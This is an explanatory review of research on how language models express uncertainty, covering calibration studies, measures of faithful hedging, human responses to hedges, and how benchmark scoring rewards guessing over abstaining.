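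The researchers picked an example to illustrate the change, in which someone asks what type of animal a garron is. BlenderBot originally replied that a garron is a type of lizard. The new system replied, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard." A garron is a small horse, so both answers are wrong, but the second gives the reader a reason to check.

### More reliable confidence, used much less often

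The researchers aimed to change the wording of answers without changing the answers themselves, and they largely succeeded. The share of confident answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose from 4.8% to 5.1%, which was not statistically significant.

The paper also reports how many replies of each kind the two systems gave. The approximate numbers below are calculated from these counts and the published percentages.

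| | Original BlenderBot | With calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 1,062 | 72 |
| Correct ones among them | about 145 (13.7%) | 28 (38.9%) |
| All other replies | 2,731 | 3,721 |
| Correct ones among them | about 37 (1.4%) | about 165 (4.4%) |

The system removed about 870 confident errors, which greatly helps people who trust what a chatbot says. But the number of correct answers stated confidently also fell, from about 145 to 28. Since accuracy hardly changed, the system still gave most of the correct answers, but it now hedged them, so they looked like the wrong ones.

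The original wording was therefore more informative than the headline result suggests. BlenderBot's confident answers were usually wrong, but they were right about ten times as often as its other replies. If each reply is classed only as confident or not, the AUROC is about 0.77 for the original wording and about 0.57 for the new wording. By this measure, the new wording was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though its confident answers were right more often. Part of the original advantage came from replies that gave no answer and so could not be correct. The new system turned many of these into hedged guesses, and the number of replies labelled as admitting ignorance fell from 1,198 to 456.

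The loss came partly from how the researchers chose the 37.5% threshold. They tried different values on 1,000 questions that they left out of the final results, and kept the one that gave the highest share of correct answers among the confident ones, regardless of how many correct answers ended up hedged. A lower threshold would have kept more correct answers confident, but it would also have produced more confident errors.

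Even after the change, confident answers were wrong more often than right. There were only 72 of them, so the true rate of correct answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 50%.

Changing the wording can also change how often a model is right. When Mielke and colleagues used the confident token for every question, accuracy rose from 4.8% to 7.7%, a statistically significant gain. This is probably because a confident reply has to give a specific answer, which replies that admit ignorance often don't do. However, only 7.9% of those confident answers were correct.

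### What the calibrator had learned

The calibrator had an ECE of 0.018 over 20 bins, but a low ECE is easy to get when about 95% of the answers are wrong. Mielke and colleagues compared the accuracy in each bin with the bin's midpoint instead of its average confidence. By that method, a calibrator that gave every answer a 4.8% chance of being right would have an ECE of about 0.023, even though it would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

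Another of their measures, which is more informative, averages the penalty −ln(p) over all answers, where p is the probability the calibrator gave to the actual outcome, whether the answer was right or wrong. The calibrator's average was 0.165, while always predicting a 4.8% chance of being right would give about 0.19. So the calibrator had learned something about which answers were right, but not much.

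Its highest estimates were the least reliable. It gave only 28 answers in the test set more than a 50% chance of being right. Its estimates for those answers averaged 61%, but only 14 of them were correct. One of the wrong answers, which it gave a 73% chance, was that Darth Vader's son is Anakin Skywalker.

The researchers also tried calibrators with less information. One used BlenderBot's internal representation of the question but not of the answer. They conclude that it predicted correctness almost as reliably as the full version. Its ECE was lower than the full version's, at 0.006, but its average penalty was 0.180, so it improved on the constant by only about half as much. A separate BERT network that used only the words, not BlenderBot's internal numbers, did as well as the full calibrator, with a penalty of 0.164.

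BERT's result makes it hard to argue that the calibrator was detecting self-knowledge in BlenderBot. It may instead have learned which questions BlenderBot tends to get wrong. The researchers note, for example, that questions with "who" and "which" were especially difficult for BlenderBot. The source of a warning may not matter to users, but a signal that reflects only a question's difficulty cannot identify the unusual cases in which a model gets an easy question wrong or a hard one right.

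BlenderBot was also a poor model for testing how well a chatbot can express doubt, because it is sensible for a system that is wrong 95% of the time to hedge nearly everything. Mielke and colleagues warn that better calibration does not make such a chatbot suitable for most uses beyond entertainment and research.

### Larger models in 2022

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested much more capable models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the letters. Calibration improved with size, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues had found for image classifiers.

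When the researchers replaced the last answer option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse, because the models chose that option too rarely.

People usually ask chatbots questions without listing the possible answers. Kadavath and colleagues therefore had a model write an answer, asked it whether the answer was true or false, and used its probability for "true" as the confidence score. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores stayed close to 50% and were poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, they became reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model several other answers it had generated to the same question also helped on short-answer tasks.

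They also trained models to predict, before writing any answer, whether they could answer a question correctly. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that was correct as the target. The table shows the results for the largest model. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a question the model can answer and 0 for one it can't. Lower scores are better, and a constant confidence of 50% would score 0.25.

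| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

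*The four training tasks were trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python, so the word problems were new to both versions.*

The arithmetic results show that a model can have good discrimination but poor calibration. After training on trivia alone, the model already ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score was not much better than a constant 50% would get. Training on arithmetic mostly corrected the size of its probabilities. On story completion, the model trained only on trivia gave low probabilities to nearly everything and did far worse than a constant 50%.

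Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether such a signal reflects only how hard a question is. They took two models of the same size, trained on different text, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly.

| | Questions only model A got right | Questions only model B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average confidence | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average confidence | 40.9% | 47.7% |

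Each model was more confident about the questions that only it could answer, so the signal contains some information specific to the model. But the differences are only about six points, which suggests that the signal mostly reflects how hard a question is in general. This is a demanding test, because questions that only one of two similar models can answer are probably borderline for both.

Confidence also changed when the researchers supplied documents. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a confidence of 18%, which rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about Idaho's.

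Most of these experiments used models that had only been pretrained. In a quick check, Kadavath and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human ratings made a model's probabilities look badly miscalibrated. Flattening the probabilities with a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

None of these probabilities appeared in the text of an answer. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to write a confidence level after each answer, such as "61%" or "Medium". They tested it on arithmetic questions because GPT-3's strengths in arithmetic differ so much from people's that copying human doubt would not work. Like Mielke and colleagues, they kept the model's answers fixed and tried to improve only its confidence levels.

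The training set contained about 10,000 questions, mostly additions and subtractions, with GPT-3's answers. The label for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that type. If GPT-3 got 19% of them right, every answer of that type got the label "19%", including the correct ones. Lin and colleagues then tested the model on two unfamiliar sets, one with questions that had several valid answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and the other with multiplication, division and related problems.

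| Source of the confidence | Several answers: squared error | Several answers: calibration gap | Multiplication and division: squared error | Multiplication and division: calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "true", after fine-tuning | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
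| The same percentage for every answer | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

*Lower is better. Squared error is the Brier score times 100, and the calibration gap is the average gap across bins of equal size, in percentage points.*

The written confidence was clearly the best of the four on questions with several answers. On multiplication and division it had the largest calibration gap, more than twice that of a fixed percentage, so the paper's claim that it generalised well to both sets is too strong. The scores also seem to vary between training runs, since another table in the paper lists squared errors of 29.0 and 12.7 for what appears to be the same method.

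The experiment is also weaker evidence about wording than the paper's title suggests. In the version that used words instead of percentages, labels such as "low" and "high" worked slightly less well than arbitrary names, so the researchers used "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom". GPT-3 learned to use these names as a code for five levels of confidence, which it could do without drawing on the ordinary meaning of any expression of doubt.

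*Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) tried to teach GPT-3 more natural phrases. When the model hedged, 74% of its answers were correct, compared with 83% when it did not. Accuracy was 79% with or without phrases that expressed certainty. The hedges were therefore a real but weak signal of whether an answer was correct.

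## Expressed doubt in current models, and how people read it

Current chatbots no longer need special training to say something like "I'm not sure, but I think it was van Dijk" when a user asks them to hedge. It is harder to tell whether the hedge means anything. Mielke and colleagues compared BlenderBot's wording with the right answers. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* proposes a way to measure faithful uncertainty, the match between a model's wording and its internal confidence. "Faithful" here does not refer to faithfulness to a source document.

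### How to measure the gap

The measurement needs two numbers between 0 and 1 for each claim in an answer.

**Decisiveness** is the probability that a reader would assign to a claim, judging only by the answer's wording. Google's Gemini Ultra model estimates this probability, using scored examples as a guide. A claim that begins with "I think" gets 0.8, and an answer that offers two possibilities without choosing gets 0.5 for each. To check these scores, the researchers rewrote 100 answers with different hedges. The average score for each hedge generally agreed with a survey of how people interpret such phrases.

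**Internal confidence** comes from asking the model the same question 20 more times and counting the new answers that contradict the claim:

confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ 20)

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

For an answer with several claims, the formula uses the average gap.

Suppose a model answers SimpleQA's question about the Dutch goal against Argentina with "I think it was Virgil van Dijk," which has a decisiveness of 0.8. In 20 more tries, the model names van Dijk 11 times and other players 9 times, so its confidence is 1 − 9/20 = 0.55. The gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0.25, so the faithfulness is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Without the hedge, "It was Virgil van Dijk" would have a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.55. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, Wout Weghorst.

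Answers that differ only in detail, such as "Honolulu" and "Hawaii", do not count as contradictions. Refusals do not count either, so a model that named van Dijk once and then declined to answer 20 times would get an internal confidence of 100%.

Some models are confident more often than others, so the researchers sort answers into ten bins by internal confidence and give each bin equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5, which is the paper's baseline. But a model that gave every answer a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75, because its average gap would be 0.25. A model can therefore raise its score by hedging more, even if it hedges the wrong answers.

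### When a model repeats the same false answer

Suppose a chatbot gives BlenderBot's wrong answer about the feathers and repeats it in all 20 further tries. Its internal confidence is 100%, so the reply "Obviously, it's feathers" gets a perfect score for faithfulness. But the same reply does badly on linguistic calibration, because the answer is false.

The 2024 paper gives the example of a model that has learned a falsehood from conspiracy channels, and argues that adding "I'm really not sure" to that claim would misrepresent the model's state. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say only better knowledge can remove them.

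They also argue that faithful uncertainty is the more achievable goal, because it can be checked against the model's own behaviour without a list of right answers. This is a practical advantage, but most people who ask a question want to know whether the answer is true, not whether the model would repeat it. A faithful hedge helps them only to the extent that consistent answers are more often correct, and consistency is only a moderately good guide to correctness.

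### Whether hedges follow internal confidence

The 2024 paper tested five models from the Gemini and GPT families on PopQA and on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. When simply asked for an answer, the models never hedged, although their average internal confidence on PopQA was at most about 80%. Their faithfulness scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on PopQA but only to 0.59 on Natural Questions. GPT-4's best score was 0.63. All of these scores are below the 0.75 that uniform hedging would get. Decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence.

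These scores assume that models use "perhaps" to express the same level of confidence as people do. Liu and Cohan (2026) do not make this assumption in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* If a model always used "perhaps" for the answers it was most confident in, a user could still learn to interpret it. Liu and Cohan told 13 models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, and tested them on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences that contained it. They did the same for sentences without a hedge.

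| Model | Error on the same dataset | Error on other datasets | Spread between expressions | Agreement in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 points | 26 points | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 points | 12 points | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 points | 22 points | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11 points | 13 points | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 points | 29 points | 0.29 | 0.46 |

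If someone worked out GPT-5's average confidence for each hedge on one dataset and used those averages to interpret its hedges on another, they would misjudge its confidence by 26 percentage points on average.

The spread is the standard deviation of the averages divided by their mean. Suppose a model's average confidence is 85% without a hedge, 80% with "probably", 75% with "I think" and 70% with "perhaps". The spread is then about 0.08, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini's small errors may therefore be weak evidence that it uses words well, because any expression predicts about equally well when they all have nearly the same average.

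The last column shows how consistently a model ranks its expressions from one dataset to the next, with 1 for perfect agreement. Most models scored fairly well, but largely because they had more confidence in unhedged sentences than in hedged ones. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, agreement fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. A user can therefore take a hedge as a rough sign of lower internal confidence, but the choice between "probably" and "perhaps" is weak evidence of how confident the model is.

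### Putting a known probability into words

A model might hedge badly because its internal confidence doesn't influence its wording, or because it chooses poor words for a given level of confidence. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested only the choice of words by supplying the probabilities. Each prompt contained 100 estimates from an imaginary forecasting program, such as 8%, 6% and 12%, for an event like a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The model then chose from two lists of seven phrases, one for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one for how certain the forecast was.

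Nine models received the same prompts repeatedly, and their choices of phrase were scored from 0 to 1 according to whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers. GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase each time a prompt was repeated, and scored 0.96 for likelihood. Qwen3-32B scored 0.78, and most of the smaller models did much worse. GPT-5.4's phrases were also only 8 points away, on average, from the probabilities experts attach to them.

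No model scored above 0.40 on how certain the forecast was, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that even leading models lack reliable words for this kind of uncertainty. Their test probably exaggerates the problem, because all the forecasts were fairly precise. For an event with a probability of around 45%, nearly all the estimates fell between about 32% and 59% in the least certain forecast and between 42% and 48% in the most certain one. "Completely uncertain" would describe neither forecast well, yet the score penalizes a model for leaving any phrase unused. When the researchers scored the same choices against the variance of the forecasts, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57.

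So at least one recent model can express a given probability in suitable words. If such a model still hedges in the wrong places, its internal confidence probably isn't affecting its wording.

### A model trained only on classical Chinese

One possible reason is that ordinary pretraining doesn't teach a network to connect the two. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 318 million parameters trained only on classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early 20th century. The model got no later training in how to answer questions or admit ignorance.

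Perplexity is higher when a text is less probable under the model. On short descriptions of historical events, with 92 of each kind, the model's average perplexity was 31 for real events and 75 for invented ones, such as an emperor ordering the conquest of the Arab Empire. It was 133 for real events with a fictional detail, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flight. The model's probabilities therefore contained information about which events were real.

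The wording of its answers did not reflect this. The model expressed ignorance in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions and in only 3.5% of its answers about things outside its training text. When asked about Bitcoin, it wrote fluently about the ritual jades of the Zhou dynasty. Chen and colleagues trace the hedges to a courtly formula, "this foolish minister does not know", which officials in the old texts often used before giving a detailed answer. The model had learned where the phrase usually appears, which had little to do with ignorance. Chen and colleagues treat the difference in percentages as only suggestive because it comes from successive stages of a single training run.

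They also tested seven English and Japanese models, bringing the total to eight. Six of the eight gave real history a lower perplexity than invented history, and none hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. Given the prompt "the population of Mars is approximately", the largest English model continued with 6.6 billion people.

This supports the view that a model doesn't learn to admit ignorance just by learning to predict text, but the evidence is limited. The English models answered only 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions, too few to detect a modest difference. Those questions also differed from the statements used to measure perplexity, so the study doesn't show a model failing to express doubt about the same facts to which it had assigned low probability. The largest model had only 1.56 billion parameters.

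### Prompting and training a model to express doubt

The simplest remedy is a better prompt. MetaFaith, from 2025, tells the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and has special access to it. But when Liu and Cohan tried a prompt of this kind, the spread between expressions fell from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B, which made the model's hedges harder to tell apart by internal confidence.

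In October 2025, Eikema and colleagues published Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which fine-tunes a model on answers with hedges that match its internal confidence. The method inserts these hedges using simple sentence templates. Yona and colleagues point out that any fixed training set of this kind can teach a model false doubt, because the right hedge depends on what the model has stored, and training changes that. For example, the set might teach the model to say "I'm not sure" about a fact it has stored.

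Reinforcement learning avoids this by judging new answers as the model changes. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used it as follows:

1. The model answers each question several times and attaches a confidence score to every sentence.
2. A program estimates the internal confidence in each sentence from how well the sampled answers agree, and works out the share of scores that come close to it.
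3. The model predicts this share for its own answer.
4. The reward favours answers whose scores match internal confidence. It also favours correct answers.
5. If an answer's scores match better than average, the program multiplies that part of the training signal by 1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².
6. After training, another model replaces the scores with hedges such as "probably".

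The fifth step, the new one, is meant to teach the model to judge its own performance. When 75% of an answer's scores match, the multiplier is 2 if the model predicted 75% and 1.94 if it predicted 50%. The step therefore nearly doubles the weight on faithful answers even when the prediction is mediocre, which may account for part of its effect.

Liu and colleagues tested their method and the two earlier ones on ten datasets, using a revised version of the 2024 faithfulness measure.

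| | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With the fifth step | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same, with hedges instead of scores | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

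MetaFaith lowered each model's accuracy by three or four points. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning did not change Llama's accuracy but lowered Qwen's by 17 points. Another group developed that method and Liu and colleagues ran it themselves, so its developers might have got better results.

The new method improved faithfulness most and raised accuracy, by ten points for Llama. The reward also favoured correct answers, so learning to express doubt may not be what made the model more accurate. The gain in faithfulness is unlikely to come from uniform hedging, because the scores matched internal confidence about equally well at every confidence level. Much larger models did worse even with a MetaFaith prompt, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 0.70 and GPT-5 scoring 0.61.

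The paper reports that its method beats ordinary reinforcement learning by "up to 63%". That figure is for Qwen, whose faithfulness had fallen slightly under ordinary training. For Llama the improvement was 9%. The Llama results also show that a model's wording can match its internal confidence more closely even when that confidence is a poorer guide to whether its answers are right. Llama's Brier score, which here compares internal confidence with correctness, was worse with the new method (0.26) than with ordinary reinforcement learning (0.20).

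*Retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration*, from May 2026, aims at correctness instead, although its developers also use the word "faithfulness". Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model as it is and edit its answers. In the version that worked best, a program samples 20 answers and finds the largest group with the same meaning. If 16 of the 20 agree, the starting confidence is 80%. A formula fitted to questions with known answers then corrects this figure:

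corrected confidence = σ(w × ln(c ÷ (1 − c)) + b)

Here c is the starting confidence, σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, and w and b are fitted to the data. If answers with 80% agreement have been right only half the time, the corrected figure will be about 50%. The program then looks up hedges that readers would take to mean roughly that level of confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer to include one. Unlike faithful uncertainty, this method can add doubt to an answer that the model repeats every time, if such answers have often been wrong.

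Across five models, the calibration error of the wording fell by 45% to 59% on three test sets when the researchers fitted the formula to questions from the same set. The method is supposed to change only the hedge, not the answer, so accuracy should stay the same. Yeh and colleagues checked this indirectly, with a classifier that measures how much of the original content remains after editing. The method also needs 20 samples for every question, which takes a lot of computation. Three small language models stood in for readers in judging the wording, although the researchers compared their judgments with human ones.

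### What people do with a hedge

None of these scores measures whether hedges help people. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024, by a different Kim and colleagues from those who surveyed definitions of hallucination) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 participants answered medical questions, some with the help of answers from a fictional AI search engine. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") made participants less likely to agree with the system and more accurate in their own answers. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

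When people agree with a system less often, their accuracy improves only if the answers they stop accepting are mostly wrong. The experiment shows that hedges can reduce misplaced trust, but a system that hedged its correct answers as often as its wrong ones could lose this benefit. The retrained BlenderBot would be an extreme example, since it hedged nearly everything.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. When people read the model's default explanations, they overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's,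 and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

AI advice can also make people less likely to admit that they don't know something. Chen and colleagues describe five experiments from 2026 by Marcoccia and colleagues, in which 3,132 participants took part and the AI advice was deliberately wrong. In one experiment, the share who declined to answer fell from 44% without advice to 3% with it. In another condition, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 while accuracy fell. Chen and colleagues take this as a reason for models to express doubt. That is plausible, but these figures compare advice with no advice, so they don't show that people would have kept more of their own doubt if the advice had been hedged.

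### The same hedge, read differently

A hedge that works on average can still mislead individual readers. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 80% and writes "I think it was van Dijk". If the hedge is scored at a decisiveness of 0.8, the answer is perfectly faithful. But if one reader takes "I think" to mean 60% and another 95%, neither has learned the model's confidence. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite earlier research that found that people interpret the same probability words very differently, and that expert panels and the public interpret them differently too. Percentages would avoid this ambiguity, but people who are less comfortable with numbers often misread them.

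Yeh and colleagues therefore describe each hedge by a range of interpretations instead of one number. Their measure has one part for the average reading and another for how closely readers agree. A wrong answer gets the largest penalty when readers agree that it sounded confident. In one test, a group of wrong answers that the judges consistently read as confident had an average penalty of 2.93, and a second group with much less agreement had 0.49. The second group also had a lower average reading, 66% compared with 81%, so disagreement accounts for only part of the difference.

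This is a sensible way to describe a hedge, but a hedge with a low penalty can still mislead readers. If half of them take a wrong answer as certain, disagreement among the rest doesn't help them. A developer who wants readers to understand a hedge could state which part of the answer is uncertain, such as the date but not the name. This would probably help more than choosing more carefully between "likely" and "probably".

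### Do users prefer decisive answers?

Yona and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal, which is that developers have little commercial reason to provide hedged answers if people dislike them. Constant hedging slows users down and can look like incompetence, especially in fast work such as coding. User preferences may partly explain why current models sound so decisive.

The best evidence for the objection comes from preference training data. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues found that this data was biased against hedged text, which would teach a model to sound certain. The study also found that deployed models tended not to express uncertainty, even when their answers were wrong.

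Yona and colleagues reply that faithful uncertainty doesn't apply to creative writing, where invention is welcome, and that a model can flag a single date or line of code without hedging the whole answer. They offer no data on whether users would accept this. Liu and colleagues' human evaluation offers some indirect support. In 95% of comparisons, people judged hedged answers from Liu and colleagues' method more helpful than those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, an older method whose answers tended to repeat the same phrases and sentence structures. People may therefore dislike hedging partly because it is done clumsily. But both systems hedged, so the comparison doesn't show that people would choose a hedged answer over a decisive one.

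The experiment with medical questions is stronger evidence against giving users only what they prefer, because participants did better when the system expressed doubt in the first person. People who rate two answers side by side often don't know which is right and lose nothing by choosing the confident one, whereas someone who acts on a wrong medical answer may lose a great deal. The objection is probably right about developers' incentives, but that doesn't mean decisive answers serve users better. A fairer test would follow people over weeks of use and measure their preferences after they had discovered some of the system's mistakes.

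## Guessing, abstaining and how tests score the choice

Readers can check or ignore a hedged answer, but abstention removes that choice by withholding the answer. If a chatbot's answer to "When was Ann Petrie born?" has a 30% chance of being right, replying "I don't know" probably avoids an error, although it adds no information about Petrie to the model. Abstention therefore belongs to research on both factual accuracy and expressed doubt. It reduces factual errors, as better training data would, but like a well-placed hedge, it requires a signal of which answers are doubtful.

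A model also needs an incentive to act on that signal. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining gives models a tendency to guess and that most tests then reward guessing. The paper, by researchers from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, circulated as a preprint in 2025 and appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. In one example, the researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

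### Why pretraining leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues start with an easier task than writing, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in this test are valid ones from the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test. A program looks up the probability that the model gives to each statement, and labels the statement valid if the probability is above a cutoff. Their Theorem 1 says that a model that does badly on this test must also generate errors:

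err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of statements that the model misclassifies in the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts among all plausible ones. Their ratio is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
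- **δ** measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts with a probability above the cutoff, which is 1 ÷ |E|, and how often the same texts occur in the data it learns from.

The model can fail the test in two ways. It can accept a false statement, which means it has given that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes generate it. It can also reject true statements, which means their probabilities fall below the cutoff, along with those of a huge number of false ones. A calibrated model generates texts from below the cutoff as often as they occur in the data, and most of the ones it generates will be false because so few of the possible texts there are true.

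The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, so false statements on the web are not needed to explain hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also give a reason to expect a small δ after pretraining. If δ were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the cutoff by one constant and rescaling the rest to match would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining should find an improvement that simple.

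### Birthdays that appear only once

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

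The explanation uses an estimation method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text states birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are about people whose birthday it gives only once. Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthday the text has not given. A model taking the validity test can do no better than chance on these people, so it is wrong about them half the time, which adds 10 percentage points to its misclassification rate. Doubling this, as in Theorem 1, gives 20%.

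The number of people who appear once indicates how many others are missing, but the errors do not have to be about those who appear once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen, including those that appear once, and picks a random date for everyone else. Its error rate is close to the lower bound, so the bound can hardly be improved.

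The 20% is also an approximation for very large amounts of text. With N training examples, the full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

err ≥ share appearing once − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

If 20% of the examples appear once and δ is zero, this guarantees an error rate of about 18% for 100 million examples, but only about 8% for one million.

Country capitals appear many times in training data, so the bound gives no reason to expect errors, and models rarely get them wrong. But the bound doesn't explain every error. Books and articles usually appear in many places, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. Models also miscount the letters in a word because they process tokens, not letters. The researchers cite a 2026 study by Miao and Kearns that largely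 confirmed the predicted link between errors, facts that appear once, and calibration.

### What the bound does not cover

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. If the training text answers 90% of questions, this model has a δ of 0.9, and the lower bound falls below zero.

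The bound therefore applies to pretrained models that reproduce the frequencies of their training text, not to finished assistants. Later training can teach a model to abstain far more often than people do in writing, and Kalai and colleagues say that a finished model should be poorly calibrated in this sense. ("Calibration" here means agreement with the training text. An assistant can abstain often and still attach accurate percentages to the answers it gives.)

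Adding more admissions of ignorance to the pretraining text would not be enough, because the theorem already allows for them. The model would learn how often writers say "I don't know" rather than which facts it has failed to store. The model trained on classical Chinese had the same problem with its courtly formula.

### Why a guess pays

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores. If a test counts only correct answers, a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score.

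An error penalty changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L), which Kalai and colleagues call the threshold, t. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right:

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score if given | Best choice |
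|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |

The choice changes at a penalty of 1.5. A test can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving partial credit for abstaining. With 75% credit for "I don't know", an answer is again worth giving only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Error penalties are an old idea, and the AA-Omniscience index already uses L = 1. Kalai and colleagues think this penalty is better than none but does not suit every question, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. They propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question itself. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they carry a large one, as students do in exams.

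They also want developers to add such rules to existing benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when many other tests reward guessing. They examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 out of 10 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors can score 5 or 6.

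Researchers gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, first in the usual form and then with an instruction to guess when unsure.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual form:** right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| **Told to guess:** right | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| No answer | 1.5% | 0.4% |

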